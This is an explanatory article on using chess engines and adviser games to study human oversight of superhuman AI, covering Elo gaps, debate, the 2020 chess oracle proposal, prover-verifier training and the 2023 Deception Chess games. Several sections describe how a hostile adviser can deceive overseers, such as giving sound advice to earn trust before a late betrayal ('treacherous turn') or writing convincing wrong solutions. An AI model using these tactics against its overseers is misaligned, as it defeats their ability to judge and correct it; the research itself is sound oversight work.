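# Chess engines and other narrow superhuman systems as tests of human oversight

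## Capability gaps, ground truth and how chess strength is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means judging or correcting what an AI system produces, or deciding whether to act on it. This is fairly easy when the overseer is at least as good at the task as the system. In chess, that has not been the case since around the mid-2000s, when engines (programs that evaluate positions and choose moves) became strong enough to beat the best human players. Chess engines are narrow superhuman systems, meaning that each is better than every human in one domain and of little use outside it. They interest AI safety researchers because people take advice from them every day that no person could have produced, and because the result of a game lets an experimenter check afterwards whether the advice was good.

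### Judging work one could not do

People can sometimes judge work they could not do themselves because checking it is much easier than doing it, as with a finished jigsaw puzzle. Often, though, checking is not much easier, as with a research plan or a quiet chess move whose point appears fifteen moves later. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman's slides on work at Anthropic and New York University, describes the problem for language models as letting people supervise accurately in "domains the humans don't fully understand". If the system is always honest and always better than the overseer, the overseer does best by agreeing with everything, and their judgement adds nothing. Oversight is useful when the system may be mistaken or may be trying to mislead.

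To measure whether oversight works, an experimenter needs ground truth, a correct answer that the experimenter knows and the overseer does not. One way to get it is sandwiching, named for the model's place between two groups of people. Non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, and experts, who know more than either, mark the result.

Debate is a supervision protocol in which two advisers argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The hope is that each will expose the other's false claims, so that the judge only has to follow the dispute rather than solve the problem alone. In Bowman's version, the judge can check the evidence the debaters cite and may decline to side confidently with either of them. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong and nobody argues back. Bowman reports that human judges of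 debates between people about a story the judges could not read were 84% accurate, significantly better than with consultancy.

Anyone could have closed the gap in that experiment by reading the story. A capability gap is the difference in skill at a task between the overseer and the system overseen. Most oversight research has studied novice-expert gaps, which are gaps between people or models of different skill where human experts can close the gap and mark the answers. The gap between a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) and a top engine is a "real gap", meaning one that no human expert can close, however long they study the position. Whether findings from novice-expert gaps carry over to real gaps is a question of external validity, which *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) describes as the extent to which a study's conclusions generalise outside the context in which it took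 place.

### How an engine arrives at a move

An engine combines search with evaluation. The search builds a tree of the available moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. With about thirty legal moves a side, two moves by each player give some 810,000 sequences, and no program can follow them all to the end of the game. So the engine stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, which turns the position at the end of each branch into a number. It then works backwards through the tree to score each available move, assuming that its own side picks the best continuation at each turn and the opponent picks the reply that is worst for that side.

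Stockfish, a free program that has won every season of the main engine championship since late 2020, avoids most of this work with alpha–beta search. Once one reply refutes a candidate move, the program skips the other replies. It still examines millions of positions a second, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Its evaluation function used to consist of hand-written rules, but since 2023 it has been entirely a neural network. Leela Chess Zero, the best-known open-source rival, uses a larger network and examines far fewer positions.

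Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +150 means that the side in question is better by the equivalent of a pawn and a half. The unit is no longer tied strictly to the value of a pawn, and recent versions of Stockfish scale it so that +100 corresponds to roughly a 50% chance of winning in games between engines. Engines also give the principal variation, the sequence of best moves they calculate for both sides. A user can request several candidate moves, each with its own score and variation. If the scores are +120, +110 and −300, the first two moves are practically interchangeable and the third is a blunder that loses 420 centipawns compared with the best move. The output includes no explanation of why the third move is worse. The principal variation provides some evidence, since a player can follow it on the board, but it covers only one line. To check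 a different reply, the player has to run the engine again or work it out alone.

### Elo ratings and the size of the gap

Chess measures skill in Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half and a loss as 0, and if a player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the formula for that player's average score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

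The expected score is 0.5 at *d* = 0. At 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. At 800 points, the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so the expected score approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Magnus Carlsen led the International Chess Federation (FIDE) rankings in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were each 12 points behind, which gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.52 per game against either of them. The volunteers of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) rate engines by playing them against each other. In November 2026 they estimated Stockfish's rating at about 3650, at a pace of 40 moves in 15 minutes. Under the formula, the 846-point difference between Stockfish and Carlsen gives Stockfish an expected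 score of 0.992 per game. Carlsen would score about three-quarters of a point in a hundred games, which is one or two draws and no wins.

That sum is only an illustration, because the two ratings come from different pools of players. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every rating on a list would not change its predictions. The level of a list is therefore a convention, and comparing two lists requires players who have competed in both. Carlsen's rating comes from games against people and Stockfish's from games against programs, and there have been hardly any serious matches between people and programs for many years. Stefan Pohl, who runs his own engine rating list, says there have been no "realistic" Elo numbers for engines since they passed human strength, and he labels his figures "Celo", for computer Elo.

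Stockfish 18's rating varies even between lists from the same organisation. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates it 4093 at Fischer random chess and 3829 at Chess324, two variants with shuffled starting positions. If these ratings are taken at face value against Carlsen's 2804, he would score 0.6 and 2.7 points respectively from a thousand games. Among weaker engines, the choice of statistical method also affects ratings. The grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, observed that two well-known engine lists roughly agree near 3500 but diverge by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of strong amateurs. Experimenters who want an engine "of 2200 strength" therefore have reason to be cautious about its listed rating.

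None of this casts doubt on the gap itself. In August 2014 Nakamura, then rated 2798 and ranked fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5, which played without its opening book and endgame tables. He had help from an older engine in two games and an extra pawn in the other two, and lost each pair 1.5 to 0.5. Four games are a small sample, but every handicap favoured him, and engines have become much stronger since. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 44 points from version 18 to version 19, which was released in September 2026.

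An Elo rating is also an average over the opponents a player happened to meet, so a high rating does not rule out losing to a weak player. Burden asks whether a chess program that defeated a world champion and then lost to an amateur would be "good at chess" at all.

### What counts as the right answer

The ground truth available in chess varies in quality. The best source is the endgame tablebase, a database that holds the exact value of every position with only a few pieces left. Programmers build one by working backwards from all the checkmates. They find every position from which a player can force one, and repeat until each position is labelled a win, loss or draw with best play. Tablebases now cover all endings with seven pieces or fewer, including kings. For those positions, a tablebase can settle whether an adviser's claim is right without anyone having to trust an engine's judgement.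 Most decisions in a game come much earlier, with twenty or thirty pieces on the board, in positions that tablebases don't cover.

For chess positions that have not been solved, the best available answer comes from a strong engine with plenty of time. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a test of 100 positions for language models, uses Stockfish to supply its answer key. Epoch had Stockfish play games at randomly chosen strengths, then used the full-strength program to pick out positions with a single best move that the player had missed. Epoch also gave five people samples of twenty positions each. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, each found 75% of the moves, and a player rated 2265 found half. If the 2400-rated player had supplied the expert answers for a sandwiching experiment, at the same two minutes per position, a quarter of the answer key would have been wrong. The player would surely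 have done better with more time, but would still have had no way to overrule Stockfish.

The engine's evaluation is still an estimate, and it can be wrong for several reasons. The search stops at a limited depth, and a decisive event one move beyond it affects the score only through the evaluation function's estimate. Some endings need a long manoeuvre before there is visible progress, and an engine without tablebases can move its pieces back and forth until the game can be drawn under the fifty-move rule, which applies after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. An engine may also keep showing a large advantage against a fortress, a set-up that a player who is well behind in material can hold forever. In the final of a 2019 engine cup, Stockfish blundered in a seven-piece position that the tablebases list as a draw, and lost to Leela.

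Newer engines have exposed errors in older ones. In December 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, won 28 games against Stockfish 8 and drew the other 72. Stockfish 8 was then among the world's best sources of chess analysis, yet some of its assessments in those games must have been wrong. An answer key from today's Stockfish will also contain errors, though presumably fewer and subtler ones. A second engine is a useful but not fully independent check, because the developers train Stockfish's network on positions that a Leela network has scored, and the two programs may misjudge some of the same positions. An oversight experiment should therefore not rely on small differences in evaluation. A gap of 10 centipawns between two moves may vanish after a longer search, whereas a gap of 400 very rarely will.

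An engine's score can also mislead a human player, because it is calculated as if both sides will continue with the best moves the engine can find. A move that wins only if eleven precise moves follow it may be a worse practical choice for a club player than the engine's second-ranked move. An adviser who recommends the top-ranked move is right about the position, but the player may still lose the game by following that advice.

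Judging advice by the result of the game avoids this problem, since the player wanted to win. But the result is a noisy measure, because bad moves often go unpunished and a single result reflects about forty decisions. An adviser who adds 44 Elo points raises a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 0.50 to 0.56. If no games are drawn, it takes about 250 games for that improvement to equal two standard errors. Stockfish's developers, who look for much smaller gains, play tens of thousands of games to decide on one change to the program. A long series of results can show whether an adviser is worth having, but an experimenter has to go back to the engine or the tablebase to find which piece of advice was harmful.

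### How well language models play

General-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not have the playing strength described so far. In an August 2025 tournament, such models received positions as text, with no tools and no check that their moves were legal. Chessdom reported that the organisers estimated the human rating of the winner, OpenAI's o3, at 1686 and that of the runner-up, Grok 4, at 1395, both amateur levels. On Epoch's puzzles, the best model in December 2025 solved fewer than 40%. All five people did at least as well, on samples slightly harder than the full set.

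Chess ratings of AI models from 2026 are hard to reconcile. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a leaderboard of 265 models on which a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led in April with 1869. Yet the top general model in *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of test results from July that Anthropic's Claude wrote, had a rating of only 1149, and GPT-5.5 had 1119. A machine-written summary is weak evidence for exact figures. Still, a gap of about 700 points within three months probably reflects differences between the tests more than differences between the models, and one likely cause is how the tests handle illegal moves. In the same summary, Claude Opus produced a legal move 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time when given a list of the legal moves. A test in which an illegal move forfeits the game therefore measures something rather different from a test that supplies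 the list.

Models released in the autumn of 2026 may well play better. However, a general-purpose model would need to have gained more than 900 points on the most generous of these scales to match Carlsen, and Stockfish would still be far ahead of it. A model that can run code, however, can call Stockfish and pass on its answer. Princeton's Queen, a language model with a network from Leela built into it, plays at 2697, but at 514 without the network, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

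## The chess oracle proposal of 2020

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can affect the world only by answering questions. The hope is that a possibly dangerous AI would do less harm if people limited it to short messages and did not fully trust its answers. People would still have to decide which answers to act on, even though the system knew far more than they did. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed practising that decision in chess, where superhuman advisers already exist, in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*. They considered the oracle approach only moderately promising, and likely to work for a short time at best, but thought the stakes high enough to justify studying it.

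Miller and colleagues propose a chess game in which the player is advised by an oracle chosen at random at the start. A "friendly" oracle is designed to help the player win, while an "anti-aligned" oracle is designed to make the player lose by giving bad advice that seems reasonable enough to follow. Both kinds are much stronger at chess than the player and the opponent. The player knows the probability of getting each kind but not which one they have, and an anti-aligned oracle is likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it. The oracle is therefore useful only to a player who can tell good advice from bad at least some of the time.

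### The four players

Miller and colleagues wanted to train the advisers through self-play, as DeepMind had trained AlphaZero. The design has four players: the honest adviser, the hostile adviser, the opponent, and the advisee, who receives the advice and chooses the moves. All four are programs at first, because training takes millions of games. Human players could later take over as the advisee, and the advisers could learn from those games how to help or sabotage a human.

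The adviser sends a message before each of the advisee's moves. Depending on the version of the experiment, it may name one move, name several, or add reasons. Miller and colleagues also wanted to learn how much the message's length matters and whether letting the advisee ask questions helps. The answers are hard to predict, because reasons let an honest adviser show why a strange move works but also give a hostile adviser more ways to persuade.

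The advisee and the opponent should be equally strong without advice, so that the adviser's effect is easy to see in the results. Miller and colleagues proposed playing the two programs against each other without advice and adjusting their computing power until they scored equally. Training one program and using a copy in each role might not be enough, because they expected the advisee's own chess to change as it learned to deal with advisers.

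The opponent trains separately, against itself, and has no information about the advisers. If it expected the advisee to have help, the advisers would have to allow for that, which would make the game theory much more complicated. The game would also be a poor model of how people are likely to use a powerful oracle at first, which is to ask about things in the natural world, such as diseases, that do not change their behaviour when someone consults an oracle.

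To check whether the advisee is using the advice, the experimenter can have it pick a move before it sees the advice. It may then only keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposed, so any switch is a response to the advice. The drawback is that the advisee cannot use a suggestion as a hint towards a third, better move.

Psychologists use much the same procedure with people. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, participants answered general-knowledge questions, saw advice, and could then change their answers. They switched in 58% of the cases where the advice contradicted them, but their accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 63.1% because the advice was no better than their first answers. The switch rate therefore measures trust, but experimenters also need the correct answers to tell whether that trust was deserved. Choosing first may also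 make people harder to persuade. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants who had already made a judgement were sceptical of AI advice that contradicted it, and were not especially confident even when they rightly accepted it.

### When to ignore the adviser

Miller and colleagues most wanted to find the probability of honesty below which a trained advisee ignores all advice. They wrote that a threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. A lower threshold means people could get some use out of a less trustworthy adviser.

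An invented example shows how the threshold works. Suppose that the advisee wins 50% of games alone, 90% by following honest advice and 10% by following hostile advice, with no draws. If *p* is the probability that the adviser is honest, an advisee that always obeys wins this share of its games:

0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.4 that comes to 42%, so the advisee would do better alone. Blind obedience breaks even at *p* = 0.5.

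Now suppose that the advisee sees through hostile advice in half of the games where it receives it, plays those games alone, and never rejects honest advice. Its win rate with a hostile adviser rises to 30%, halfway between 10% and 50%. At *p* = 0.4 it wins 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% of all games. The adviser is still more likely to be hostile than honest, but the advisee now gains by listening. On the same assumptions, the two thresholds that Miller and colleagues mention correspond to spotting a third and three-quarters of hostile advice:

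| Hostile advice spotted | Wins at a 40% chance of honesty | Chance of honesty below which the advisee should ignore all advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 50% |
| One-third | 50% | 40% |
| Half | 54% | 33% |
| Three-quarters | 60% | 20% |

Rejecting honest advice quickly cancels the benefit of spotting hostile advice. If the advisee that spots half of the hostile advice also rejects a quarter of the honest advice, its win rate with an honest adviser falls from 90% to 80%, and its overall win rate from 54% to 50%. An advisee that rejects both kinds of advice equally often has the same threshold as one that obeys blindly. Suspicion helps only to the extent that it distinguishes between the two advisers, and a generally suspicious advisee may do this no better than a trusting one.

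A real game is more complicated than this example because the advisee receives about forty pieces of advice. Missing one bad suggestion may lose the game, but spotting one may expose the adviser for the remaining moves. A hostile adviser would also adapt during training to whatever the advisee had learned to notice. The 10% and the 50% would then be results of the training, and a high threshold might only mean that the advisee had trained badly.

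The threshold is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the player stands to lose. Suppose a player in a nearly hopeless position would win 5% of the time alone, 30% with honest advice and never with hostile advice. Following the advice improves the player's chances whenever the probability of honesty exceeds one in six, even if the player cannot judge the advice at all. Miller and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which a prize lies behind one of *N* doors and only the adviser knows which. A random choice wins with probability 1/*N*, so with ten doors the advisee should open the suggested door whenever the chance of honesty is above 10%.

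To avoid mistaking this kind of desperation for good judgement, Miller and colleagues suggested tracking the advisee's estimate of its winning chances and comparing it with its changes of mind. They also suggested a form of Go in which the payoff is the final score, so that even a losing player can always do much worse. Reporting each threshold next to the point at which blind obedience breaks even would also help. A threshold of 40% is impressive if that point is 80%, but not if it is 41%.

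### Doors, prizes and traps

The advisee's ability to tell the advisers apart depends partly on how closely a hostile adviser can imitate an honest one without defeating its own aims. Miller and colleagues analyse this using two types of equilibrium from game theory. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing only their own. In a separating equilibrium, the honest and hostile advisers behave differently enough for the advisee to work out which one it has, while in a pooling equilibrium it cannot tell. An honest adviser does best by giving advice that a hostile adviser would not or could not give, which separates the two. A hostile adviser benefits from pooling, and benefits even more if the advisee wrongly concludes that it is honest.

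They illustrate this with a game in which the advisee must open two of many doors. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The adviser knows where the prizes are and suggests a door before each choice. If the chance that the adviser is honest is not too low, the game has a separating equilibrium, in which honest and hostile advisers behave differently. The honest adviser names the great prize's door first, and the advisee opens it. If the prize is there, the advisee also trusts the second suggestion; otherwise, it ignores the second suggestion. Suppose the prizes are worth 100 and 10. A hostile adviser would lose by imitating the honest one, because it would have to give away 100 to earn trust and could then use that trust to deny the advisee at most 10.

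Miller and colleagues then add a trap that goes off only if the advisee opens its door second, and that takes away far more than the great prize gives. If the trap takes away 1,000, a hostile adviser can give up the 100 to win trust, then name the trapped door and still come out ahead. A hostile adviser now gains by copying any behaviour that would make the advisee trust an honest one, so the separating equilibrium disappears. If the advisee expects both advisers to name the great prize, finding it doesn't make the advisee any surer that its adviser is honest. With these amounts and a hundred doors, it would need to be about 98% sure before following the second suggestion.

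Chess often resembles the game with the trap, because thirty good moves do not make up for one that allows checkmate. A hostile adviser can give sound advice through the opening and save its bad advice for later. Miller and colleagues thought that their experiments might show something like Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it no longer needs to. But they also pointed out that waiting is risky in chess, because good advice improves the advisee's position and may leave it able to win without further help. A hostile adviser has to give its bad advice before then. This suggests that a record of good advice is better evidence of honesty when it has brought the advisee close to a win it can manage alone than when the position is still level.

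### Moves that look good

An advisee may reject a good move even when the adviser is honest. Miller and colleagues note that the best moves can look foreign or weak to a person, as in some tablebase endings. An honest adviser also cannot prove its honesty by what it says, because a hostile adviser can say the same things. It may therefore need to suggest moves that not only are strong but also look strong to the advisee. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, describes a similar effect outside chess, in an estimation task where people were more likely to follow an expert AI adviser when its recommendation was close to their own first judgement.

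If a natural move scores only a few centipawns less than an odd-looking one, the honest adviser should suggest the natural one. If the only winning move looks absurd, the adviser has to choose between recommending that move, which the advisee will reject, and recommending a worse one that the advisee will accept. An advisee that follows only moves it understands is safer, but it gives up much of what a superhuman adviser could add.

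Even a trusted adviser needs to know how people play chess. Miller and colleagues imagine an adviser that plays perfectly and an advisee who always obeys it. They guess that the pair might win 99% of games against a world-class human, though the true figure could be anywhere from 90% to 99.9%. To do better, the adviser would have to know which drawn positions people find hard to defend. All drawn positions are equal under perfect play, so it could learn this only from human games. A hostile adviser needs such knowledge even more, because its bad moves must look good until the opponent can exploit them.

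*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) later showed that a helper can gain more by suiting its partner than it loses by playing weaker moves. The experiment paired strong engines with Maia, a program that imitates human players, set to the level of a weak amateur. In one format, a coin flip before each move decided which partner would play it. An engine that looked two moves ahead and allowed for its partner's likely errors scored 66% against a team of Leela and the same version of Maia, though it scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. The experiment supports only part of the argument, because the partners were programs and the engines did not have to win anyone's trust.

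Miller and colleagues describe a similar trade-off outside games, in which the advisee chooses the input to a mathematical function and receives the output as its payoff. If the advisee can easily compute any output, a hostile adviser can only waste a little of its time. If the advisee can compute the output for only some inputs, an honest adviser will probably look for the best answer among those, even if a better one exists elsewhere. They were most interested in the case where the advisee can only estimate the output. A suggestion may then look attractive, but its true value is probably much better or much worse than it looks, depending on whether the adviser is honest or hostile.

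They also suggested giving the advisee honest and hostile advice at the same time, without saying which was which, or letting the two advisers debate in front of it. In another variant, the hostile adviser has a narrower aim, such as getting a queen captured. This would test whether the advisee can deal with an adviser whose goals only partly conflict with its own.

### Limits and hazards

Miller and colleagues acknowledged that practice with a chess adviser would not prepare people for an oracle that could manipulate its human controllers into acting against their own interests. They also worried that AI developers who had outwitted a chess oracle might think they could safely handle a far more capable one. To address these concerns, they proposed varying the game, the gap in strength, the length of the messages and the probability that the oracle was honest. If the same strategies kept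 working, there would be some reason to expect them to work elsewhere. If not, people could try to identify the conditions under which they can handle an untrustworthy oracle, and use one only under those conditions.

Hostile advisers could be dangerous in themselves. In a simulated bridge-building task, a hostile adviser would look for designs with a catastrophic flaw that is hard to detect. A criminal could pass such a design to real builders, or an engineer could use a mislabelled file by mistake. In a simulated biology task, the adviser might in effect search for bioweapons that look beneficial. Miller and colleagues suggested erasing some hostile strategies before anyone saw them, and acknowledged that knowing how to train hostile advisers might be hazardous too. Miller and colleagues (2021) left this discussion out of a shorter version presented at a workshop, but kept the warning about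 overconfident developers.

### Has anyone trained the advisers?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a trained pair of honest and hostile chess advisers, although volunteers have played games in which people took those roles. The closest work on the honest side is by Hamade and colleagues, who trained one of their engines on games in which Leela and Maia played as a team.

The experiment closest to the whole design used school mathematics. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a language model at OpenAI to write solutions in two roles. It earned reward for correct, convincing solutions in the "helpful" role and for wrong, convincing ones in the "sneaky" role. A much smaller model judged how convincing the solutions were, and the researchers retrained it in each round to recognise correct ones. They then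 gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, the contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately, though the sneaky result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Kirchner and colleagues also varied the capability gap between writer and judge, which bears on a question Miller and colleagues had asked. Training worked when the judge had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the writer's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak writers whose solutions were hard to check. With equal power, the judge did not become harder to fool from round to round. They could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but this kind of training may help only within a certain range of gaps.

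The model that wrote the helpful solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided most of this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. Accuracy after rewriting was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the earlier method. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

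These experiments do not answer the question that Miller and colleagues raised. An adult with more than 45 seconds could solve most school problems unaided, so the gap in ability came from the time limit. The contractors also only marked solutions and were not playing a game they could lose. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) had groups of language models choose chess moves together and found that warning them about a possible impostor made them play worse even when there was none.

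## Deception Chess and the chess debates of 2023

In the autumn of 2023, volunteers ran an experiment similar in design to that of Miller and colleagues, with people as the advisee and the advisers. The idea came from a Facebook post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who suggested giving a chess player advice from three experts, two of them lying, and seeing whether the player improved. The experiment was a stand-in for a plan to have AI systems do people's "alignment homework", meaning the research needed to make AI systems safe. Under that plan, people would have to recognise sound proposals from systems that they could not trust and that understood the field better than they did.

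### The rules

On 25 October, Zane (2023) described a version of the game in *Lying to chess players for alignment* and asked for volunteers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. The advisee, preferably a beginner, plays an opponent who would normally win. Three advisers, all stronger than the opponent, suggest moves and give reasons. One adviser is honest and wants the advisee to win, while the other two want the advisee to lose. Roles are assigned at random, and a hostile adviser does not know which of the other two is honest.

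The advisee should lose without help and win by always playing the honest adviser's moves, so the result gives a rough idea of whose advice prevailed. One commenter also wanted to try a weaker opponent, because losing to someone the advisee normally beats would be much better evidence that hostile advice does harm. A majority vote is also dangerous with two hostile advisers, since they win it whenever they agree.

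Zane barred the advisers from using engines, because someone who relays Stockfish's move cannot explain the reasoning behind it. A computer played as the opponent, as a commenter had suggested, because a program plays at a fixed strength. Zane also wanted to stop the advisers from playing disputed positions out to the end, though commenters doubted that anyone could enforce this.

One volunteer, a FIDE master named Chris Land, described how a hostile adviser might work. Land's students often pick a weak move because they never saw the strong one, not because they considered and rejected it. A hostile adviser could therefore argue, correctly, that a weak move is better than two even weaker ones, without mentioning the good one. Zane liked the idea and recommended deleting the comment before any potential advisee read it.

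### Game 1

The first game took place within days. Alex, the advisee, played at roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers at about 1500 to 1600. Zane was the honest adviser, and the hostile ones were Adam Yedidia and a LessWrong user called aphyer. The opponent was Komodo 12, a computer player on Chess.com. Its official rating was 1600, but in *Deception Chess*, an account of the game from 3 November, Zane put its real strength at 1200 to 1300. At the midpoints of these guesses, the Elo formula gives Alex, playing without help, an expected score of about 0.09 against Komodo, and an adviser about 0.85.

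Alex sent a screenshot after each move, and all four people discussed the position in a group chat. The game had a limit of three hours and took about two and a half. The hostile advisers first recommended good opening moves to avoid being identified.

White's first serious mistake came on move 17, when Alex pushed a pawn deep into Black's half of the board. Adam, a hostile adviser, had suggested the push. Zane, the honest adviser, let it through after seeing two replies that were fine for White but missing a third, in which Black attacked the bishop helping to protect the pawn. An engine would then have given up the pawn. Zane made the mistake worse by advising Alex to push the pawn further, and Komodo captured it a few moves later.

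The turning point came on move 21, when Alex had to choose between moving the queen to the middle of the board (Qd5) and a more timid queen move (Qd3). Zane recommended Qd5. Aphyer objected that the queen might get trapped there, and suggested that Zane was plotting to help Black. Alex believed aphyer and played Qd3.

Aphyer thought he had invented the danger, but the engine later showed that it was real. He had believed Qd5 was clearly the best move and was pleased to have talked Alex out of it while gaining his trust. On d5, White's own pawns would have stood diagonally behind the queen on both sides, and Black's bishop could have cut off its retreat by moving to the square directly behind it. By aphyer's account, the biggest effect of his advice was to save Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game.

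Komodo then weakened its king's defences, gave up a pawn for nothing, and soon lost its queen for a rook. Alex was winning easily when the hostile advisers resigned. When asked who had been honest, he gave a 70% probability that it was aphyer.

Alex had concentrated on judging the moves and spent little effort on finding out who was lying. He took agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal and avoided anything that looked risky. The advisers kept proposing moves that he recognised as good but would not have considered himself, and he found it much easier to compare suggestions than to come up with a move. His approach is sensible when any adviser may be lying, but move 17 shows its limit. When all three advisers agree, the advisee learns that the honest one has no objection, but this is only as reliable as the honest adviser's judgement of the position.

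Adam was better than Alex at identifying the honest adviser, and finished 90% sure that it was Zane. He had an advantage, because he knew that he himself was lying and so had only two candidates.

Zane's mistake over Qd5 also shows how hard it can be to tell an error from a lie. Land had predicted that against a fairly strong opponent, almost any human advice would look deceptive even when well meant. Good advice can look suspicious too. On move 30, nobody trusted Zane's recommendation to give up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame. Zane later wondered whether an honest adviser should hold back such moves, but thought it risky to help someone by being less than honest with them. A commenter suggested saying openly that one move is best but looks suspicious, and recommending a safer one as a hedge.

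Lying was also difficult. Adam once suggested a king move that everyone else thought was terrible, and then felt unable to withdraw it. He reasoned that an honest adviser would not change their mind because two probable liars and a much weaker player disagreed, so he kept recommending the move until it became a running joke. Aphyer planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray Alex late in the game, but Komodo collapsed before he got the chance. Miller and colleagues had pointed out this risk of waiting.

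Alex would have been a clear underdog without advice, so the advisers probably helped him. But Komodo's blunders made the win much easier than you would expect from the ratings, and one of the two hostile advisers never really tried to make him lose. Aphyer thought he had played the role too badly for anyone to learn much about a superhuman AI from the game.

### Game 2

The advisee in the second game, Max Thibodeaux, was new to chess. All three advisers were rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com. Conor Bekaert was honest, while Blake Young and Henri Lemoine were hostile. The opponent was Komodo 10, whose official rating of 1400 was inflated, and the time limit was again three hours.

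Max did not know chess notation well, and this caused trouble from the start. He may have misunderstood the advisers on his second move. On move 15 they recommended advancing the pawn at the edge of the board one square, and he advanced the pawn next to it instead. Two moves later Conor strongly urged him to exchange queens to simplify the game, but Max followed Blake and Henri and kept the queens on.

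Max's decisive mistake, as Black, was capturing a rook with his knight on move 22 (22...Nxa1). His queen and Komodo's stood next to each other, and either could take the other. The knight had been protecting his queen until the previous move, when it moved away to give check. Max could have taken Komodo's queen first, let Komodo recapture, and then taken the rook. Instead he took the rook at once, and Komodo took his queen. A queen is usually valued at nine pawns and a rook at five, so this was a very bad trade for Max. Komodo checkmated him twelve moves later.

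Blake had suggested the capture, and Conor had insisted it was a horrible blunder. Max thought he was running out of time and played it immediately. After the game, he said he was sure Blake had been lying. If he was already sure on move 22, he acted on advice he did not believe, but he may have decided this only after seeing the result. He had also misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar. Once Zane told him there were two, he named Henri with 90% confidence.

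Alex won while trusting the wrong adviser, and Max lost but correctly named both liars afterwards. Neither result is a good measure of how well people can spot a hostile adviser. A study of oversight would need to record the advisee's suspicions before each move, as well as the moves and the final guess.

Zane found it worrying that the hostile advisers had done better when the gap in skill was wider. Max could not follow variations longer than one or two moves, so the advisers had to talk about general plans, which made it harder for Conor to show that his suggestions were better than the others. A wider gap could plausibly have this effect, but the advisers were also different people, and Max was struggling with the notation and the clock, so one cannot tell from the comparison with game 1 whether the gap was the cause.

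### Was the confusion a flaw?

Zane described the notation trouble and the short time limit as confounders. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a person who relies on AI for safety research will also be confused about the situation, unsure of the rules and short of time. The commenter thought an experiment without these difficulties would test something easier than the real problem.

Another commenter, Bezzi, accepted the point about time but not about notation. Nearly every legal move in a chess position is bad, so a beginner who keeps getting the notation wrong would lose even with three honest advisers. The first commenter replied that people also make basic slips in code and algebra, and that preventing such slips is part of an adviser's job. Three honest advisers could have stopped the game for a few minutes to teach Max the notation. If the honest adviser in a mixed group is too afraid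 of seeming to waste time to propose this, the experiment has found out something important. (Conor and Zane had in fact explained some of the notation during the game.)

Bezzi compared the set-up to giving a hard programming task to a grandmother who has never written a line of code, and said that nobody would put her in charge of AI alignment. The first commenter thought the comparison might be quite accurate, because today's researchers may understand the skills needed to align a superintelligent system about as well as that grandmother understands programming.

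Zane agreed with Bezzi about the notation, arguing that people in the real situation may not know which actions will work but will at least know what they want. Zane also conceded that the time limit was part of the design and that "confounder" was the wrong word for it. Still, when a time limit pushes an advisee into a blunder, the result mostly reflects haste. The game took only a little over two of its three hours, so Max seems to have suffered more from the fear of running out of time than from an actual shortage.

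Both sides could have learned more from a control game. Before any of the games, a commenter on Zane's proposal had suggested giving the advisee three honest advisers, to see how much harm conflicting but well-meant suggestions do. A loss in such a game would have shown that Max could lose without being lied to, while several wins would have made his confusion over the notation an unlikely explanation for his defeat. This comparison would have worked without first clearing up his confusion.

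Deception Chess had no control game and ended after two games, which are too few to estimate how often hostile advice succeeds. LordWilmgaddark looked for more advisers in *Deception chess*, a notice on Chess.com, and later reported that the organiser had cancelled the project. The advisers were amateur club players whom any master could have corrected, so neither game tested the gap between humans and a superhuman system. In game 1, even the honest adviser recommended a move that might have lost.

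### Willis's debates

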